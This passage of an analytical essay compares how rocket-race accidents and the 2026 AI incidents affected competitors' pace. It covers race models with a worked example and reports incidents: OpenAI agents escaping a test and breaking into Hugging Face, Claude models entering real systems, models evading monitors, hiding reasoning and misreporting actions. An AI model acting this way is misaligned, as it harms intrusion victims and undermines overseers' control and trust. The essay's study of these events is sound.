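The paper then examines more than 111,000 American liver transplants. The usual method produced strong signs of learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it produced in random data. A corrected method, which used only the outcomes of recent operations, produced little evidence of learning. If anything, when a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at that hospital was more likely to die.

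None of this proves Madsen and Desai wrong. The paper lists their study among those that use a similar model, but it does not reanalyse the launches, and it acknowledges that extra variables in a particular study may reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai allowed old knowledge to fade, which may help with the running totals, though less so for failures, because knowledge gained from them fades so slowly. It is still very plausible that builders learn something from a destroyed rocket, but the 89 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks.

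*Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen, 2022), a later study of launches from 1957 to 2017, found that organisations generally learn better when they launch at a faster pace, but benefit from slowing down after a recent failure or when the work is new or complex. The R-16 was new and had recently failed, yet its second missile went through testing almost exactly as fast as the first. The study supports the idea that launch organisations can learn from failure, but it isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from the same two researchers and covers many of the same launches.

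### What secrecy did block

The first spacewalk is a better example than Bondarenko of a secret that put Americans in danger. In March 1965 Alexei Leonov nearly died outside Voskhod 2 because he struggled so much to hold on and move around. Soviet officials and cosmonauts told the world it had been easy. Oberg argues that this led NASA to underestimate the work, and that it nearly lost an astronaut in mid-1966 when he unexpectedly ran into the same difficulties. The cosmonauts admitted only about a decade later that they had faked their first reports.

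NASA had years of its own evidence about oxygen fires, but in 1965 it had hardly any experience of working outside a spacecraft. Only the Soviet Union could have warned NASA, and it offered false reassurance instead. A truthful report would have given NASA's engineers a reason to test whether a man in a stiff suit could do the work, though it would not have guaranteed that NASA prepared properly.

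Secrecy therefore probably harmed a rival most when the rival had not yet tried the same thing. Within the Soviet Union, it kept bad explanations, as at Plesetsk, from people who might have corrected them. However, American researchers had published warnings about the danger of oxygen, including one that NASA had paid for.

Khrushchev, who was the Soviet leader when Bondarenko died, came to favor disclosure after he lost power. When the Soyuz 11 crew died in 1971, he said in his recorded memoirs that the government should announce the cause so that scientists could prevent another such accident, and that it should tell the United States what had gone wrong.

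## Should a competitor be expected to slow down after an accident?

A competitor has good reason to slow down after an accident if it learns something alarming about its own technology from the accident and can count on its rival to slow down too. If either condition is missing, it will often do better to keep racing, even if it thinks the race is dangerous. Most of the mathematical models of technology races built since 2013 roughly support this conclusion.

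Many of these models come from people worried about artificial intelligence (AI), and they usually describe a disaster that ruins everyone, including the winner. The rocket accidents killed the competitors' own people but did not end the race. In these models, an accident of that kind matters mainly because it can change what a team believes about the danger ahead or its rival's lead.

### The trade-off between safety and speed

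*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *1 − s* and otherwise works.

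A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. That sounds odd, but Armstrong and his colleagues thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Both teams choose the same *s*. Now one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so it gains *esε/μ*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the extra risk costs it *ε/2*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

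*es/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.*

If the importance of skill (*μ*) and the enmity between teams (*e*) are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of these races end in disaster. If the enmity were halved, both teams would choose complete safety. A larger *μ* also makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skipping precautions.

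### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

If the teams can instead see each other's capability and one leads by *Δ*, the second team must set its safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's to overtake. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth just under *s − Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *(1 − e)s*. Overtaking is the better choice only if *s* is greater than *Δ/e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.8 means a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent chance.

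With two teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When the teams know each other's capabilities, a close race is enough to make the winner reckless, even if both are strong. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own.

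In this model, the leader should become more careful when an accident leaves a rival far behind, but everyone should become more reckless when an accident brings the leader back level with its rivals. Soyuz 1 is not a good example of this, because its managers had planned the crewed flight before the Apollo 1 fire.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. They added "decisiveness", which measures how much a small lead improves a competitor's chances. Early in a technology's development, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains little. Public knowledge of capabilities then makes the race safer than private knowledge does, because a state that can see it is well behind tends to stop taking risks. When a race is very decisive and the rivalry is bitter, public knowledge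 is more dangerous than private knowledge, as in the older model.

They also found that risk rises when states care less about disasters. They expect autocracies to care less than democracies, which leads a democracy racing an autocracy to cut back on safety too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical evidence is weaker. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly revealing how few ICBMs it had. But the United States did learn this in 1961, and they themselves report that its force then grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965.

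### Waiting for a safer version

In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state chooses in each round whether to deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more.

In one example with fairly low enmity (0.3), the states' behaviour depends on the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time a state uses it. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both states use it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold off while the leader uses the weaker version. Above 20 per cent, the leader can hold off as well.

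If an accident raised both states' estimates of the risk from 10 to 15 per cent, it would change nothing, but a rise from 15 to 21 per cent could make both hold back. A repair can undo that restraint. If engineers cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent, both states return to the most powerful version, and the race as a whole can become more dangerous than it was before the repair. Economists call this risk compensation. The rebuilt Apollo command module may have had a mild effect of this kind on George Low, who trusted it enough to propose sending a crew to the Moon without a lander.

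*Safety Not Guaranteed* argues that the most reckless competitor is a capable state somewhat behind a bitter rival, because it can win only by cutting corners. If that state catches up, the shared risk falls. An accident that sets a competitor back slightly could therefore make it more dangerous, but a large setback might persuade it to give up.

### What an accident does to the calculation

An example with invented numbers shows when an accident should slow a race. Teams A and B can each go fast or be careful. If they choose the same pace, each wins half the time. If only one goes fast, it wins 80 per cent of the time. A fast winner causes a disaster with probability *d*, and a careful winner never does. Each team values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.4 and a disaster at 0. If both go fast, A's expected value is *(1 − d) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4)*, or *0.7 × (1 − d)*.

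At first, A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the technology is fairly sound, with *d* at 5 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it is treacherous, with *d* at 60 per cent. Its overall estimate of *d* is therefore 16 per cent. Then one of A's tests kills people. A believes the chance of such an accident was 10 per cent if the technology is sound and 60 per cent if it is treacherous. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance that the technology is treacherous rises from 20 to 60 per cent, and A's estimate of *d* rises to 38 per cent.

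The table shows what the race is worth to A at both estimates, and at 55 per cent in case the accident is even more alarming.

| What the teams do | *d* = 16% | *d* = 38% | *d* = 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A goes fast, B is careful | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| A is careful, B goes fast | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Both go fast | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Before the accident, each team does better by going fast, whatever the other does. They end up with 0.59 each, although both would have preferred to be careful and get 0.70. If both raise their estimates to 38 per cent, each does best by matching the other, so they can slow down together, but only if each trusts the other to do it. At 55 per cent, a team does better by being careful even if the other races ahead. The best choice changes at about 22 and 47 per cent, so an accident that raised the estimate only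 to 20 per cent would leave both teams racing.

If B never hears of the accident, it still believes that *d* is 16 per cent and goes fast. A knows this, so it goes fast too (0.43 against 0.40), even though it now thinks the race has a 38 per cent chance of ending in disaster. By hiding the accident, A loses its chance of a joint slowdown.

Now suppose B blames the accident on A's incompetence. It raises its estimate of the danger from A's work to 38 per cent but leaves its estimate for its own work at 16 per cent. This makes B slightly keener to race. If A is going fast, B's advantage from going fast too rises from 0.12 to 0.15, because B now thinks a victory for A would probably be worth less. General Kamanin implied a similar judgment when he blamed the Apollo fire on American haste. Such a judgment could be right, since the fire was weaker evidence about Soviet cabins, which did not use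 pure oxygen, than about American ones.

The accident may also set A back, which gives B room to be careful. Suppose B now wins 70 per cent of the time when both go at the same pace, and half the time when it is careful and A goes fast. If both put the danger at 38 per cent, B should be careful whatever A does, and A should then be careful too. But at 16 per cent, B would still race if A did. A lead makes it easier to be careful, but a team that sees no danger still has no reason to slow down.

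The Soviet managers had this kind of room to slow down before Soyuz 1 but did not use it. They had domestic deadlines to meet, which these models leave out.

### Trust, and seeing a rival stop

More elaborate models produce similar zones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Only racing is stable when the hazard is low, only holding back is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. The firms can hold back even though they care only about their own profits.

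*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) fixes the risk that racing causes a catastrophe at 15 per cent and varies how bad the two states think the catastrophe would be. It finds the same three situations and a fourth, in which the leader pauses out of fear but the state behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker, because its players keep racing no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The example above shows one way this could happen. If a fast team were certain to beat a careful one, A could not reduce the chance of disaster by being careful while B raced, since B would win and run the same risk. The size of the disaster would then not affect A's choice.

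Trust depends partly on what the competitors can see. In *Racing to the Precipice*, seeing how capable a rival is can be dangerous. Seeing that a rival has stopped, however, can help end a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that if two rational firms can each see immediately when the other stops, and development is dangerous enough, the race ends at a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. After an accident, a competitor that wants its rival to slow down should make its own slowdown easy to verify, which it can do without revealing everything it knows how to build.

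A little evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, which the researchers attributed partly to fear of falling behind. A game can't reproduce the fear of a real catastrophe, but the results suggest that one competitor's caution can encourage the other's.

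### Would a disaster stop AI research?

People who write about AI use the term "warning shot" for an accident serious enough to change what governments or developers do but small enough to recover from. Some expect a major AI disaster to sharply curtail research, which arguments have not done.

Roussel and colleagues give this hope a theoretical basis. If states come to believe that losing control of AI would be bad enough, stopping would be in their own interest. They think opinion is already moving that way, partly because of incidents in which AI systems behaved unpredictably. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field) until it is demonstrably safe. But the poll measured public opinion, and governments and companies decide whether to race.

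*Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI systems have already deceived people and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that the world has mostly ignored it. Each new attempt is only a little more competent than the last, so none seems like news. It also argues that a disaster people survive would almost certainly involve a fairly weak AI, and that they could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say they must quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

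The supplement's main example is COVID-19. Experts still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. The possibility alone might have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, but as of August 2025 that research was continuing largely unhindered. After the September 11 attacks, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. On this view, an accident mainly helps those who have a plan ready and know how they want others to interpret the accident.

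The best reply is that competitors' indifference to past accidents is weak evidence of how they will respond to the next one. If they respond only once their fear passes a certain level, several accidents can bring them closer to that level without any visible effect. A response can also slow AI down without being well aimed, as the supplement concedes. A government frightened by a biological attack might restrict large AI systems in general.

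In the worked example, the outcome depended on whether B read the accident as evidence about its own technology or about A's competence. Sceptics can reasonably reply that a company with billions at stake has a strong incentive to choose the second reading. The history of Apollo gives them some support, because NASA explained away earlier oxygen fires and, even after three astronauts died, repaired the spacecraft and carried on to the Moon. The AI accidents of 2026 tested both views more directly.

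### Could AI developers learn as NASA did?

The same supplement uses Apollo 1 to argue that AI developers could not make good use of a warning anyway. It says NASA was close enough to a working rocket to find out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven crews it later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, nobody can trace the fault this way, because developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part. They retrain the system until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without removing the cause.

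This overstates what NASA knew, since the review board never found the cause. A footnote in the supplement describes damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe as only the probable cause. NASA succeeded by removing the conditions that had made a spark deadly. An AI developer could try something similar by limiting what its systems can reach and do, even without understanding why one of them misbehaved.

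Yudkowsky and Soares still have the stronger argument about very capable systems. NASA's engineers understood fire well enough to list those conditions, and they could rebuild the cabin and burn it again to check their work. A capable AI, unlike a fire, might look for a way around its safeguards. Developers also tend to follow a failed system with a more powerful one, and safeguards that worked on the first may not work on the second. Apollo shows that engineers can recover from an accident without finding its exact cause, but not that they can do so when they can't predict the technology's general behaviour.

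### Other differences between rockets and AI

The rocket accidents mostly harmed people who worked on the rockets, and after the Apollo 1 fire the other astronauts defended NASA. If an AI accident killed thousands of bystanders, the survivors would be much less likely to defend the developer, and restraint would be more likely.

A closer parallel to the disasters in the models is the physicist Edward Teller's fear in 1942 that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He urged the American government to delay development. His colleagues calculated that the danger was remote, though some worry remained. The United States had started the project in fear of a German bomb, and it carried out the first test in 1945 despite the possible threat to all life on Earth.

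Recovering from an accident may also be harder with AI than with rockets. Once NASA had grounded Apollo, the spacecraft could not kill anyone in flight. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a pause as removing the danger of training a more powerful AI, but not the danger from AIs already in use, which falls only as safety research catches up. Software is also easier to copy than hardware. Stafford and colleagues point out that a thief who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon itself, without the work of building it that stolen plans for a physical weapon would require.

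Finally, the Moon race had two serious competitors, while several companies in more than one country are developing advanced AI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 and no team knows any team's capability, two teams take no risk but five run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. In Gan's scenario, three companies get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast, but they illustrate how little one company can do alone. If one of the three adopts the slower pace after an accident, the others slow only part of the way.

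## Did the AI accidents of 2026 slow AI development?

The AI accidents of 2026 delayed the companies involved by weeks, whereas the accidents of 1967 stopped crewed flights for a year and a half or more. Competitors kept releasing new models, although one accident prompted a rival to search for similar accidents of its own. None of the 2026 accidents is known to have killed anyone, so they are a weaker test than Apollo 1 or Soyuz 1 of whether accidents slow competitors.

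### What happened

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, running programs and carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. In July 2026 they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI said they had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

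METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the break-in. OpenAI first blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later said that an internal research model was mainly responsible.

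OpenAI's August technical report describes an earlier incident in May, when agents used a piece of shared software to communicate with one another in ways nobody expected. In early July agents compromised the same software and caused an outage. OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). NASA had responded in much the same way to the oxygen fires before Apollo 1.

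The agents were running with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to show what they could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the accident happened in a test that the organisers wrongly thought was contained, just as the Apollo 1 fire happened in a test that NASA did not class as hazardous.

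On 30 July Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, reported three similar accidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that another company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it wasn't. The Anadolu news agency reported that these tests went back to April.

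On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an accident in its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. In this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that when the models came across evidence that they were on the real internet, they may have reasoned their way to the convenient conclusion that they were still in a simulation. They were also willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. But Anthropic acknowledges that the tests were confusing, and in one case the imaginary target had the same name as a real website.

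In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed government websites without authorisation, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. One of the systems belonged to the Australian government, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* ("OpenAI delays new model, and safety becomes the top priority for leading developers"), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At about the same time, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited access to the internet.

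### Who told the public, and when

The companies disclosed these accidents far sooner than the Soviet government admitted the R-16 explosion.

| Accident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told the public, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Claude models enter real systems during tests | From April | Late July | Anthropic on 30 July |
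| Claude Mythos 5 acts without authorisation in a British test | By 4 August | By 4 August | UK AI Security Institute on 4 August |
| OpenAI agents access government websites | By late September | By late September | OpenAI in late September |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | About 20 September | About 20 September | OpenAI by 25 September |

The blogger Dubach gives the dates of the July break-in, which ended when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police and the public before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that they were probably its own and said so the next day. The Soviet government also made an announcement the day after its 1960 rocket accident, but it falsely reported an air crash.

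OpenAI had little choice but to admit it, because the victim had already gone public and the police were involved. Anthropic's disclosure is probably better evidence of candour, since it came from the company's own investigation.

OpenAI's admission prompted that investigation. Nine days later, its main rival had found and reported three accidents of its own, which may have gone unnoticed for up to three months. I know of no case in the rocket races where one side's openness helped the other so quickly.

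OpenAI also disclosed much of the cause. Its technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after its admission, while Apollo 1's review board took about ten weeks to report. The first descriptions of the incident had needed some correction. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services.

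But the accidents announced that summer were probably a small part of the total. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### OpenAI's first pause

The break-in mainly interrupted reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI also stopped some of its researchers' work with its most advanced models. The company said meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

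OpenAI's largest planned RL run was on hold for longer. Fortune reported on 18 August that the run was still on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. If the hold began when OpenAI identified its agents, it lasted 39 days. Smaller-scale work continued during the hold, but OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs in September.

The accident's effect on OpenAI's next product is harder to measure. The company released GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model at the time, on 3 September, 44 days after it admitted the accident. The accident therefore can't have delayed Astra by much more than six weeks.

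The delay caused by the Hugging Face incident was probably shorter, because OpenAI had another reason to wait. It had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model it rated "Critical" for this ability, and OpenAI's rules required stronger protection against criminals who might misuse such a model. Some of that work would have delayed the release even without the incident, much as the late lunar lander would have delayed Apollo without the fire.

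These delays were mostly voluntary. The R-16 explosion destroyed the missile and damaged its launch pad, but OpenAI's models and computers still worked after the break-in, so it could have resumed training within days. Doing so in the same environment would have been very reckless, however, so waiting was about the least one could expect from a responsible company.

The break-in was also close to an absorbed accident, in the sense used earlier for the rocket programmes. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Nothing about the launch suggested OpenAI had changed its goal.

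### The second pause and the shelved model

About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run with new security requirements, a configuration error gave a research model internet access. This time OpenAI paused training of its most capable models more broadly. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

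OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training. It said it had found no route out that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than having found no route at all.

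On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot external review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches.

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI also said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra was more persistent than its predecessor, but it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and did not always describe its actions accurately.

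This was disappointing because GPT-6 Astra had seemed better in just these respects. OpenAI had built a test based on the Hugging Face accident, with very hard tasks and tempting targets that the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did. The next version was worse at staying within its instructions.

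Shelving GPT-6.1 was OpenAI's clearest act of restraint in 2026, because the company had already built the model and could have sold it. OpenAI gave up that one release but kept competing. Its decision resembles the Soviet decision not to send a crew around the Moon in December 1968.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore got a new Astra between 17 and 47 days later than the planned October release. But it was a different model, and possibly a better one, so even this delay exaggerates their loss. OpenAI was meanwhile raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which suggests that its investors did not think the accidents had ruined its prospects.

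### Anthropic's partial pauses

Anthropic paused less of its work. After the incidents it stopped outside organisations from testing its unreleased models' ability to attack computers, and briefly stopped its own such tests. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, although some high-risk environments (training tasks and their scoring) were waiting for human review.

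Anthropic had made larger changes in the spring, before it knew about any of the accidents, so the accidents probably explain only part of its caution. In April it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Its managers thought the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences.

That month Anthropic also froze changes to its RL environments for about four weeks, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, such as rewards for cheating and tasks that were impossible to complete. The freeze shows that a competitor can slow down without an accident, although Anthropic did not stop training, and the precautions didn't catch the problems with outside tests.

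After the accidents, Anthropic ran an experiment similar to one in the Apollo 1 investigation, in which NASA rebuilt the cabin and set it on fire. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

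The experiment supports Anthropic's suspicion that faulty training contributed to the accidents, because it shows that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to much more dangerous behaviour. It doesn't show that this happened in the accidents themselves. Anthropic was also testing its own explanation on its own models, and it says cheating in training was not the only cause.

### Did competitors ease off?

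Anthropic and Google both announced new models during OpenAI's second pause. Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, the day OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1. Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first.

These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because a company finishes most of a model's training well before releasing it. The September releases show that competitors were willing to keep selling AI, but not how fast they were training the next generation. Sonnet 5.5 also had protections against cyberattacks that Anthropic had previously reserved for its stronger models. Still, the releases make it unlikely that OpenAI's troubles had frightened its rivals into waiting.

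Anthropic's partial pauses are the best evidence that one company's accident slowed another. OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to investigate, and Anthropic found accidents and stopped some of its training to deal with them. It would presumably have found the accidents eventually, but it might have trained for months longer first.

OpenAI's rivals also had a misleading picture of its pace for part of the autumn. The second pause was public by 25 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for more than three weeks a competitor that relied on public statements could have believed that training was still paused. A company will find it harder to trust a rival's pause if it may not learn for weeks that the pause is over.

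There is too little public evidence to say whether Chinese developers changed pace. Yicai's article treats the delay of GPT-6.1 as a sign that safety is becoming a condition for releasing a model, and says that competition over capabilities has not stopped. But it is about OpenAI and Anthropic and does not discuss how Chinese companies responded.

The commercial rivalry continued. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra just days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and boasted that the model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

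### Calls for a slower pace

The accidents did change how company leaders talked about the race. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter on pacing the frontier, meaning the development of the most advanced AI. The letter called for greater coordination. Anthropic attributes the increased discussion of pacing to the summer's accidents. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier".

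Amodei wanted AI's capabilities to improve more slowly but did not want training to stop. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a hostile article that quotes the essay, reports his view that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also called for a slowdown.

The accidents were not the only reason for these calls. Yicai describes a September paper in which 22 researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI could speed up its own development as it took over more of the research. The commentator Andrew Curran thought attitudes among people he knew at AI companies had begun to shift in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, because of what they were seeing in internal tests. This is one man's impression, but it fits Anthropic's worries in the spring.

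Governments did less than the companies said they wanted. According to CBS News, President Donald Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in which the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, is voluntary and has no legal force.

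The United States also announced on 25 September that it would set up a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help each government distinguish an accident from an attack, since an AI agent that breaks into a foreign government's computers might look very much like a spy. But like the 1968 agreement on rescuing astronauts, it would help competitors deal with an emergency without requiring them to slow down.

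### November

By late November, the argument had moved from how to contain models during tests to whether companies should train more powerful ones at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described a widening gap between what AI could do and how well people could control it. The sources said that some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or invented misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some employees thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models.

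The sources were mostly anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed a recent model's pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) to strengthen security. It also pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were in internal testing at OpenAI.

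Some politicians wanted faster action. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year, and Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the employees to tell the public what they knew. Both are Democrats, and the Republican president had already refused to slow AI development.

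On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in an essay that the whole industry accept common limits. Companies would train more powerful models only as they became able to understand and control them. OpenAI published figures on its own progress in pretraining at the same time. Altman called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while.

A common limit could reassure each company that its rivals would hold back too. The published figures might help, but rivals would need some way to check them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) ("New AIs are already too powerful to be released") notes that the proposal did not commit any company to stop, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published four days before Pachocki's essay, set out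 how the company meant to contain, test and monitor its models while it continued to build them. The day after the essay was published, OpenAI began offering a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT.
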